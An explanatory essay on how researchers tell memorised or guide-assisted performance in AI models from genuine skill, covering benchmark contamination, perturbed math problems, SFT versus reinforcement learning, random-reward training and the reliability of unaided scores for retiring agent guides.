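A model's mention of a missing document is evidence that it once had such a document, for the same reason that Darwin's useless similarities are evidence of common descent. The mention doesn't help finish the task and is hard to explain unless the document once existed. A student who writes "as shown in the solution above" on an exam paper with no solution above gives similar evidence of having seen one elsewhere.

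The trace can also persist through further training. The researchers gave their models 60 more rounds of reinforcement learning without guides, rewarding only success. Afterwards, the models still cited absent guides at 69% to 86% of the earlier rate. An outcome-based reward doesn't discourage a false citation in a successful attempt.

Telling the model not to mention the guide raised the share of successful attempts with an unsupported reference from 39% to 52%, partly because the model began to cite that instruction.

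But developers can remove this trace. Liu, He and colleagues trained a small program to find sentences that cite the guide, then excluded them from training or had another model rewrite them. With rewriting, the main ALFWorld model completed 85.4% of tasks and cited an absent guide in 1.8% of attempts, close to the 1.5% rate before any training. SKILL0's model cited absent guides in only 2.9% of attempts (8 of 274) without this step, probably because SKILL0 rewards a model for its results and never makes it imitate a finished text.

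The absence of citations is therefore only weak evidence that a model had no guide. An examiner who looked at 20 randomly chosen tasks would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one citation from the copy trained on 773 guided attempts, about a 45% chance with the SKILL0 model, and about a 25% chance with the original model.

A citation is also better evidence of how a model learned than of how it solved the task in front of it. The model that went looking for the lamp had no guide when it found it. It may have acted on a habit from guided practice, or done something it would have done anyway. It might even have learned the phrase from another model's guided attempts.

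### A model's own solutions and supplied ones

The most complete form of help is a full solution, and developers often train models on these. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce written solutions word by word, usually from people or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts. If models could apply a skill to new tasks only after learning from their own attempts, a transfer test would show where the skill came from.

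Chu and colleagues gave the best-known argument that reinforcement learning (RL) prepares models for unfamiliar problems better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains them on supplied solutions, in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). Their tasks included combining the numbers on four cards to make 24 and finding a route through city streets. They trained models under one set of rules and tested them under another. In the card game, the jack, queen and king might all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained by RL coped with the new rules and with changes in how the images looked. Models trained by SFT did not, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a continuous decline in their performance on unfamiliar versions.

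But the models that coped with the new rules had also trained on supplied solutions. Chu and colleagues gave them supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, because the models needed it to produce answers in a stable format. The models' success shows that reinforcement learning added something, but it isn't evidence that they learned without supplied solutions.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues looked for the same difference outside artificial tasks. They tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics to see whether the models had also improved at other tasks, such as answering science questions, writing code and following instructions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) summarises the results as showing that models trained in mathematics by reinforcement learning tended to improve in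 other areas too, while those trained on supplied solutions often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

Getting worse at an old task is different from failing to learn a new one. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons measure whether training damages abilities a model already had, not whether it adds new ones that transfer. A model that has forgotten how to hold a conversation may still have learned mathematics well from supplied solutions. A model trained by reinforcement learning may do well on a broad set of tests mainly because its training changed it less. Huan and colleagues found that such models stay closer to their starting point.

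The same paper argues that the earlier experiments put training on supplied solutions at a disadvantage. Chu and colleagues didn't use solutions with long written reasoning, and Huan and colleagues trained for a fairly short time. A model that sees only short solutions has less chance to learn a general method, like a student who copies the number 72 without the steps that lead to it. Students can learn well from worked examples if the examples show the reasoning and the students study them.

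Other researchers have since narrowed the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by improving the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) does this by filtering the data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks if the data are suitable.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, test whether reinforcement learning generalizes better because it gives a model more solutions to learn from. The model produces many attempts at each question, so it may learn from far more solutions than a model trained on a fixed set. When the researchers gave supervised fine-tuning as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, its performance on unfamiliar tasks improved greatly. When they matched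 the total number of attempts, the two methods did equally well. Solutions from a careful mixture of sources also worked much better than solutions from a single larger model. With both the larger number of solutions and the mixture, supervised fine-tuning outperformed reinforcement learning.

The experiments by Hou and colleagues used two families of Qwen models, so the balance may differ in other models. But the experiments do show that a model can learn from supplied solutions and still transfer the skill. Suppose that, under the conditions of the early studies, 60% of models trained on their own attempts would pass a transfer test, compared with 30% of models trained on supplied solutions. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of a model having learned from its own attempts. If both methods used the same amount of data, the pass rates might be equal and the ratio would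 be 1. If the supplied solutions were better mixed, the ratio would fall below 1, and a pass would be evidence that the model had learned from supplied solutions.

An examiner would therefore need to know how developers trained a model before deciding what a pass on a transfer test implies about its training. The developers may have used more than one method. Many train a model on supplied solutions first and use reinforcement learning afterwards, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* reports that this sequence performed best in one comparison, after researchers corrected software errors that had favoured the other methods. The models that Liu, He and colleagues trained are even harder to classify, because they learned from solutions they had written themselves with the help of a guide that somebody else had written.

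## New versions of a problem and transfer to new tasks

Switching off search and tools doesn't remove what a model memorised in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the beginning of a question. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as it appears in the MATH-500 benchmark, which asks how many values of *n* make 2^24 a perfect *n*th power. It then gave the correct answer, 7.

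Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model trained for mathematics, received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

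A closed-book test on MATH-500 would therefore give the Qwen model credit for many answers it could produce without reading the whole question. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as reproducing a previously seen sequence almost exactly, an ability that typically fails when the text changes more than slightly. An examiner can therefore test for memorisation by changing the problem.

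### One problem in five versions

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, use a word problem about a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. An examiner could change this problem a little or a lot:

| Version | Example | Answer | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, no help | The call above | $31 | Needing help during the test |
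| New numbers | $0.80 a minute for 15 minutes, then $0.60; a 40-minute call | $27 | Recalling the answer |
| New wording | A boat costs $8 an hour for three hours, then $5 an hour; a seven-hour hire | $44 | Recognising the text |
| Changed condition | Any call longer than ten minutes costs $0.50 a minute from the start; a 60-minute call | $30 | Using the old method without checking that it fits |
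| New field | A worker fears that a raise into a higher tax band will reduce take-home pay. Is that right? | No, the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold | Knowing the idea only as a rule about prices |

As with the changed seating problems, the examiner learns more from a pass and less from a failure at each step down the table. A student who gets the tax question wrong may not know how tax bands work. A wrong answer to the fourth version can be more informative, because a student who answers $31 has probably applied the old method out of habit, while one who answers $25 has made some other mistake.

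*ReverseMath* (2026) describes another kind of change, which keeps the story but asks for a different quantity. For example, if the original problem asks for the cost of a call and the answer is $31, the new version gives the cost and asks how long the call lasted. Remembering the original answer does not help solve the new version.

Suppose an agent gave the correct answer of $31, and the examiner wants to know whether it worked the answer out or recalled it. Both kinds of agent will pass if they see the same problem again, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the numbers change, perhaps 90% of agents that worked it out will pass, but only 5% of those that recalled it, which gives a ratio of 18. Passing is then strong evidence that the agent worked the answer out, but only if few agents that recalled the answer also know the method.

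### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call it near transfer when people apply a skill in a situation much like the one where they learned it, and far transfer when the two situations seem unrelated. Applying what one learned from the phone problem to the boat problem is near transfer, and applying it to the tax question is farther transfer.

*When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) describes transfer along nine dimensions. Three concern what people transfer: the kind of skill, how the examiner measures the change in performance, and how much people have to remember for themselves. The other six concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, whether people work alone or together, and the form of the task, such as writing or speaking. Barnett and Ceci consider it a mistake to estimate one overall effect for far transfer,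 because studies of far transfer may have changed quite different dimensions.

A classroom exam changes several of these dimensions even if the question is identical to the homework. The student works in a different place, several days later, alone and for a mark. Rerunning a frozen model changes none of them, so researchers can change only the wording or only the field and attribute a drop in performance to that change.

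### The first tests with new arithmetic problems

GSM8K, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems. By 2024 the best models answered more than 95% of its test questions correctly, and many researchers suspected contamination. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, without help from AI.

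A drop in scores on new problems means little if they are harder, so the researchers compared the two sets. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 of the old problems and 4.36 of the new ones. Others who tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five succeeded 22% of the time, barely better than guessing. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets.

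The worst models did 8% worse on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse in almost every version and size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to show larger drops, which is a sign of memorisation.

But even the models whose scores dropped most could solve new problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, and it still answered more than half of the new problems in GSM1k correctly. Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that its developers kept the test questions out of only their largest model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to reason even if its training data included the answers. If so, a model that solves a new problem may still have recalled its answer to the old one.

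Later in 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them. Changing the names made little difference to most scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Scores fell further when the researchers made the problems longer, for example by adding a third price to the phone problem that applied after 25 minutes. The score of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, barely dropped when only names and numbers changed.

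Mirzadeh and colleagues reduced models' accuracy most by adding an irrelevant detail to problems. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell by up to 65%. The researchers suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

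Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the part of the study that changed names and numbers, using 20 of the original models. If a problem is hard for a model, all its versions will be too, so fifty versions of one problem aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence. After allowing for this, they found a statistically significant change in performance for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in four of those eight.

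The causes differed from model to model. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model could write code to do the calculation, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. Another model's drop disappeared when the prompt made the model list the known quantities first. Only two models had drops that Długosz and colleagues could not explain except by patterns learned in training.

The other 12 models may still have lost a little accuracy, because 100 original problems are too few to detect a small drop reliably. The study also left out the irrelevant details, which had caused the largest drops. Still, the study gives a strong reason not to conclude from a small drop in score that a model had never really reasoned.

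### Changing the problem so that the old method fails

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested the fourth kind of change, a new condition that makes the old method fail. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, the collection MATH-500 comes from, and had mathematically trained PhD students write two versions of each. The simple version needs the same method as the original, while the hard version looks almost the same as the original but can't be solved that way. The models worked without tools.

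| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

An examiner who tested o1-mini only with the simple versions would have found no problem. But the hard versions require harder mathematics, so a lower score on them doesn't by itself show that a model relied on memory. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 mistakes from each of two models, all made on hard versions of problems that the model had solved in an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods, so most of the mistakes had some other cause.

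In one problem, which resembles the seating problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give presentations. The chance that the three are in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. The second presenter can be anyone, and the other two can take the neighbouring seats in two ways, so 20 of the 720 possible orders work and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12. In 20 repeated attempts it was right half of the time, and the researchers attributed 30% of its mistakes to this confusion. A single failure would therefore have been poor evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem.

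The simple versions showed very clearly that an older model, MetaMath-13B, had succeeded on MATH's training problems largely because it had practised those particular problems. MATH has one part for training models and one for testing them. The model solved 53 of the 164 original problems from the training part but only 12 of their simple versions. On the 115 problems from the testing part, it solved 6 originals and 9 simple versions.

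### Problems newer than the model

New mathematics contests, like LiveBrowseComp's questions about recent events, can keep models from answering from memory. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on such contests. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 AIME, an American high school contest, than on the 2025 AIME, which suggests that their training data included the 2024 problems.

The weakness of this method is that contests vary in difficulty from year to year. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports a gap that could be mistaken for evidence that a model had memorised many old answers. The model, whose training data ended in July 2024, solved 58.5% of a set of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, but only 36.7% of the 30 problems from 2025. Most of the gap arose because the model reached a conclusion less often on the new problems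 (37% of the time, compared with 62%). When it did reach one, it was right on all of the new problems and 90% of the old ones.

Memory may explain a small part of the gap. When the model failed to finish its reasoning, it still got 6.6% of the old problems right and none of the new ones. Those correct answers account for about 2.5 points of the almost 22-point gap. The 36.7% score on the new problems could also easily be 17 points too high or too low, because there were only 30 of them.

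New problems are more useful for checking whether training has improved a model, because researchers can test it on the same problems before and after. *Seirênes* (2026) reports that a model released in September 2024 improved from 5.3% to 17.8% on AIME 2026 after further training. The model's original training data cannot have contained those problems, so the improvement can't come from recalling answers in that data.

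New problems can also end up in the training data of later models. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) notes that GSM-Symbolic was public before Claude Haiku 4.5's training data cutoff, so that model may have been trained on the variants themselves.

### What current models do with new versions

The drops in accuracy on new versions of problems that drew attention in 2024 have mostly shrunk or vanished for the strongest models. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict the output of 684 short programs, with the original inputs and with ten new inputs for each. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was right 99.1% of the time with the original inputs and 99.4% with the new ones. Four models did better on the new inputs than on the original ones.

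Irrelevant details have also become less of a problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added distracting material to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Only the performance of GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, collapsed. The newer o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash held up, but they came out after the original problems and the early variants, so they may have trained on similar ones.

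Models' accuracy still drops moderately when longer tasks are disturbed. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on scientific tasks that take several exchanges. Adding 13 kinds of disturbance lowered their average accuracy from 88.7% to 83.2%.

Models still memorise benchmark questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) removed one wrong option from multiple-choice questions and asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to supply it. Nobody can deduce the exact wording of a wrong option from the question, so a model that gets it right has probably seen it before. All three models reproduced the missing option much more often for older benchmarks than for newly written questions.

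Small models can also memorise a lot of text. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found strong signs that four models with two to four billion parameters had memorised GSM8K, and minimally changing the problems' text reduced the measured contamination to zero.

The same model can therefore have memorised a benchmark and be able to solve new problems like those in it. This makes it harder to tell how a model reached an earlier answer. In 2024, a large drop in score on new versions was at least a warning that some of a model's old answers came from memory. A current model may show no drop and still have recalled many of them. To find out, researchers need to test for memorisation directly, for example with the incomplete questions that Wu and colleagues used.

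### Skills that were there before the training

A later test can also lead us to credit the wrong training for a skill. If a model does badly on a pretest, trains, and then does well without help, it seems to have learned the skill during that training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an exception when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning and rewarded its answers at random.

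Training with random rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the model can't have learned mathematics from them. It must have had most of its final ability before this training.

Shao and colleagues found that the training strengthened the model's habit of reasoning by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. During training with any of the misleading rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more. The same rewards seldom helped Llama or OLMo models, and often made them worse.

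Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could strengthen an existing habit. The training method limits how much each update can change the probability of a word. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can move only between 40% and 60%. A word at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, but the limit blocks fewer of the upward pushes on words that were already likely, so the model gradually does more of what it usually did.

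Wu and colleagues think the model usually recalled the answers to MATH-500 problems. They wrote a program to generate long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and repeated the training on those. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. They also found that much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from the format of the test. The pretest understated the original model's ability because the model did badly when its prompt contained the special markers used for chatbots. Training largely brought its score back to what it could already achieve without them.

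Contamination may not be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved copies of an OLMo model with random rewards and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared a copy from the end of the model's general training with one from shortly afterwards, after training on more specialised material had begun. Both were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later copy, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Only the copies differed, so the later copy's extra improvement depended on what that copy already contained before the random-reward training.

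The best of 16 runs took the later copy from 13.5% to 80%, but picking that run requires knowing the correct answers, and the average gain was far smaller. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question open, with contamination, the model's general strength and the unequal limits on updates as rival explanations.

On any of these explanations, a low score before training is weak evidence that a model lacked the skill. In an example from Mao and colleagues, two saved copies each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems before training. After the same training with ordinary, correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Similarly, a student who fails a pretest because of its unfamiliar notation, then copies the homework and passes on Friday, may have learned little from the homework except the notation.

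### When failing a new version is misleading

Animal psychologists have used changed versions of a task for decades, and one of their best-known tests, the trap-tube task, shows how a failure can mislead. As *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* describes it, an animal uses a stick to get food out of a transparent tube. Food that reaches a hole in the middle of the tube falls into a trap.

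Capuchin monkeys were the first animals tested on pushing food out of a tube without losing it in a trap. An animal that succeeds may understand that food falls into holes, or it may only have learned to push the food away from the trap. To tell which, researchers turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless. An animal that understood the trap should then stop avoiding it. A capuchin that had learned the task kept avoiding the trap, and so did chimpanzees, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. Researchers took this as evidence that the animals had been following a simple rule all along.

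Then Silva and colleagues (2005) gave similar problems to adult humans, who, much like the apes, tended to avoid the harmless trap. Adults know that food doesn't fall upwards, but avoiding the trap has no downside, so they have no reason to change a habit that works. The inverted tube tests whether a subject will give up an unnecessary precaution, and even people who understand the task often keep taking it.

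Small changes to the equipment also affected performance. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that great apes did better with a wider tube that let them use the stick more freely. Their earlier failures were partly due to the difficulty of handling the tool.

Later versions of the task use a better control. *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving* describes a tube for dogs with a working trap on one side and a harmless one that looks much the same on the other. The dog tilts the tube to make the food roll out, and loses the food if it chooses the wrong side. It can't succeed just by avoiding traps, because there is one on each side.

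The changed phone problem meets the same standard, since the old method gives $31 instead of the correct $30. The kiwi problem comes close, but people usually include a detail in a question because it matters, so subtracting the five small kiwis might be a reasonable guess about why the question mentions them.

Models can also fail a new version of a problem for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors alone lowered GPT-5.4's score from 95% to 79% on 100 questions about everyday physical situations. That drop is not evidence that somebody else answered the original questions. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that changing the numbers in a problem also changes its mathematics. Its own tests change only how the problem is presented, but a failure may then reflect trouble with reading.

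In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded several physics benchmarks and found that faulty questions, answer keys and grading had made leading models look much weaker than they were. In many cases, a model had solved the problem correctly but the official solution was wrong. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems in every set at least once in four attempts.

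New versions are especially likely to contain such errors, because few people have tried them. When Zhang and colleagues made GSM1k, they had a second person solve each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and discarded the problem if the two answers differed. About a third of the initial 2,108 problems failed this check, though they required only grade-school arithmetic. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) applies similar checks to rewritten programming problems and counts a failure only if the model could solve the original. A teacher who writes a new seating problem the night before a test should at least have a colleague solve it first.

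## How repeatable an unaided score is

Drawing a conclusion from an unaided test assumes that a second test would give much the same result. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how far that is true for AI models.

Public libraries offer up to about 100,000 written guides for AI agents, similar to the household guides in SKILL0. Models need fewer guides as they improve, and a library should stop offering a guide to any model that can manage without it. The researchers call this retiring the guide, and it was the practical problem they began with.

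The study drew guides at random from a public collection and used a DeepSeek model to write a task for each one. Each task states a goal but leaves out the knowledge in the guide, and has a hidden grading checklist. Another model removed checklist items that any competent attempt would pass, such as whether a file exists. The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, attempted each task three times with the guide and three times without it. Its score is the share of the remaining items it passed, averaged over the three attempts, from 0 to 1. Three other models did the same tasks. The published data cover 1,251 guides.

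### What the gain can't show

The researchers focus on three combinations of each guide's aided and unaided scores. The counts are for Qwen3.6-27B and the 844 guides whose tasks passed a validity check.

| State | Score with the guide | Score without it | Guides | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internalised skill | 0.7 or more | 0.7 or more | 271 | Retire the guide |
| Guide still needed | 0.7 or more | Below 0.4 | 198 | Keep it |
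| Model fails either way | Below 0.4 | Below 0.4 | 73 | Keep it and try to repair it |

Most of the other guides had at least one score between 0.4 and 0.7.

The gain can't separate the first state from the third. Take one guide with scores of (1, 1) and another with scores of (0, 0):

*1 − 1 = 0 and 0 − 0 = 0, so both guides have the same gain.*

*A rule that depends only on the gain must therefore give both the same verdict.*

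In the data, 82 guides have the first pair of scores and 18 have the second. The same proof applies to any other measure of a guide's contribution that is zero whenever the two scores are equal.

More runs of the task make the two scores more exact, but they don't prevent the mistake and can even make it more likely. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a task, with or without the guide, and a library retires any guide whose two success rates differ by less than 0.1. After three runs each way, there is a 41% chance that the two rates will differ, in which case the library will keep the guide. After thousands of runs, the rates will almost certainly differ by less than 0.1, so the library will retire the guide.

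SKILL0 and SKILLC use the gain to decide when to withdraw a guide during training. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, use it to prune a library of guides. They switch guides on and off at random over a set of tasks and remove the guides whose average effect is close to zero. *Beyond Gain* applied this rule with a cutoff of 0.1 and one task per guide. The rule retired 166 of the 271 guides for internalised skills, but also 42 of the 73 guides for tasks that the model failed with or without them. When each of the other three models was used as the main one, the rule retired between 59% and 65% of the guides in that last group.

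This is a harsher test than the rule was designed for. Wang, Zhou and colleagues average over 15 tasks and first split up guides that help on some tasks and hurt on others. They also want to remove guides that don't help, whatever the reason. In *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also retire guides that add little, but they warn that such a guide may be redundant, noisy or obsolete rather than internalised by the model.

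Guides often make no difference. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, tested 98 public software engineering guides in 3,920 pairs of runs, one with the guide and one without. The result was the same in 2,711 pairs. Both runs passed every check in 1,313 of these, and both fell short in exactly the same way in the other 1,398. Some of those shortfalls were probably small, since runs passed about 77% of the checks on average, but a gain of zero didn't mean that the agent had mastered the task.

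Significance tests can also leave out repeated results. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared agents with and without guides on office tasks, using a standard test that counts only the tasks whose result changed. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 94 questions about financial documents. The published totals imply that it got 66 right both times and 16 wrong both times, so the test excluded those 82 questions. The paper does report the repeated failures separately.

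Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) defend the gain in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*. They argue that a score alone mixes the quality of the guide, the strength of the agent and the leniency of the judge, and that subtracting the unaided score removes the last two. They are right if the goal is to judge the guide. But a library that wants to know whether a model can do the task alone needs to measure the model's strength on it, which the subtraction removes.

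Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore retire a guide when the unaided score is at least 0.8. This rule retired 209 of the 271 guides for internalised skills. It retired none of the 73 for tasks the model failed either way, but that is true by definition because those tasks all have unaided scores below 0.4. For a fairer comparison, the researchers applied each rule to one task and used a second task to determine the guide's state. The gain rule then retired 45% of the guides for skills the model lacked either way, compared with 14% for the unaided rule. This comparison used only 29 decisions, so the true difference could be from 7 to 52 percentage points.

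A library can also fix the gain rule by adding a minimum aided score of 0.7, which lowers the 45% figure to 7%. The gain is therefore safe to use as long as somebody also looks at the scores behind it. For example, a teacher who finds that a class does equally well on seating problems with and without phones should check that the class didn't fail both times.

### Checking that the task needs the skill

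A high unaided score may mean that the model has the skill, or that the task was too easy to require it. Wang, Yao and colleagues accept a high score only if at least one of the three other models scores more than 0.1 higher on the same task with the guide than without it. Such a gain means that the guide contains something useful for the task that a model may lack.

Qwen3.6-27B scored at least 0.8 without the guide on 424 tasks, but only 52.6% of those tasks passed this check. The researchers take this to mean that nearly half of the high scores came from tasks too easy to test the skill. Low scores don't need the check, because a task the model fails can't have been too easy for it.

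The check can also reject a good task. If all four models already have the skill, the guide helps none of them, and the result looks the same as for an easy task. The researchers therefore recommend including a weaker model. When a task fails the check, they write a new one, and if that one also fails, they keep the guide and give no verdict.

Teachers could use a similar check. If students who have read a chapter do no better on a question than students who haven't, a correct answer is little evidence that a student has learned what the chapter teaches.

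### Repeating a task and changing it

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things tested, so 1 means a repeat would give the same results and 0 means the scores are all noise. Reliability depends on what changes between tests. When the model repeated the same task, the reliability of its unaided score, averaged over three runs, was about 0.90. When it did a different task for the same skill, the reliability was 0.41.

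The researchers could calculate the second figure because 135 of the guides had two tasks. They divided the variation in single-run scores into three parts: 0.046 came from differences between skills, 0.053 from the choice of task, and 0.036 from differences between runs. Averaging three runs divides only the last part by three:

*reliability across tasks = 0.046 / (0.046 + 0.053 + 0.036/3) = 0.41*

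Even with unlimited runs, the reliability would rise only to 0.46, because the variation between tasks would remain.

Tests of people show the same pattern. Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024), in *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*, studied an exam in which each trainee specialist assesses two real patients, with a different pair of examiners for each patient. Two examiners' marks for the same patient correlated at 0.91, though the examiners could discuss and change their marks first. A trainee's marks for the two patients correlated at only 0.30. Each trainee would have to assess 11 patients for the exam's reliability to exceed 0.8, the usual minimum when the stakes are high.

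Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, found that practical tests of schoolchildren and US military personnel needed between 8 and 35 tasks to reach a reliability of about 0.8, while a single trained marker might be enough. When people do each task only once, they may do well because the task suits them or because they are having a good day. A later reanalysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, corrected part of the original explanation by showing that both effects matter. Researchers can separate them more easily in a frozen model, since they can run the same task again with no memory of the first attempt.

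A library needs a verdict as well as a score. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to measure how well two sets of verdicts agree. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If two tests give the same verdict on 75% of guides, and chance alone would produce 57%, kappa is (75 − 57)/(100 − 57), or 0.42. When the task changed, kappa was 0.42 for verdicts based on the unaided score and 0.23 for verdicts based on the gain. The difference is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.38.

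The gain had a reliability across tasks of only 0.15. A model that is good at one kind of task tends to score well on every task of that kind, with or without the guide. Subtracting one score from the other to get the gain cancels most of this ability but leaves the noise in both scores.

Low reliability limits what an examiner can infer from a score about anything else, including the past. A score's correlation with another quantity normally can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, which for one task is 0.64. Even if a model's training completely determined its skill, its score on a single task would reflect that training only imperfectly.

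### More tasks or more runs

The split between tasks and runs also shows how to spend a limited budget. The variance of the error in an unaided score is:

*0.053 / number of tasks + 0.036 / total number of runs*

Suppose a model's true level on a skill is 0.6, so the library should keep the guide. Running one task three times gives a standard error of about 0.25 and about a 22% chance that the score wrongly reaches 0.8. Running three tasks once each lowers the standard error to about 0.17 and the chance to about 12%. A short retest of a job applicant also has a large standard error, because it has few questions.

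Wang, Yao and colleagues estimated the share of all guides that each design would misclassify. The reliabilities in the table follow from their variance figures.

| Design | Runs per guide | Reliability across tasks | Guides misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, three runs | 3 | 0.41 | 16.1% |
| One task, nine runs | 9 | 0.45 | 15.2% |
| Three tasks, one run each | 3 | 0.61 | 11.4% |

Three runs on different tasks are better than nine runs on the same one. The error rates are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting results, since the same method predicted that 28% of verdicts would change with a new task and only 25% did. The researchers calculated that one run per task is best unless writing a task takes more resources than about three runs.

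Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, similarly found that repeating programming tests adds little, because a model usually gets the same result each time. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems. On average, a model passed or failed all five times on 79.7% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error in a typical model's score by only 14%. The researchers recommend two or three runs to measure the noise, then using the rest of the budget for more problems. They used a setting that makes models' answers fairly consistent, and repetition would matter more with a less consistent model.

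An examiner can save money by setting extra tasks only in borderline cases. When the first unaided score is close to 0 or 1, a second task typically changes it by only 0.07. In *Beyond Gain*, adding tasks only for scores within 0.2 of the threshold reduced the estimated error to 11.1%, at three quarters of the cost of adding them for every guide.

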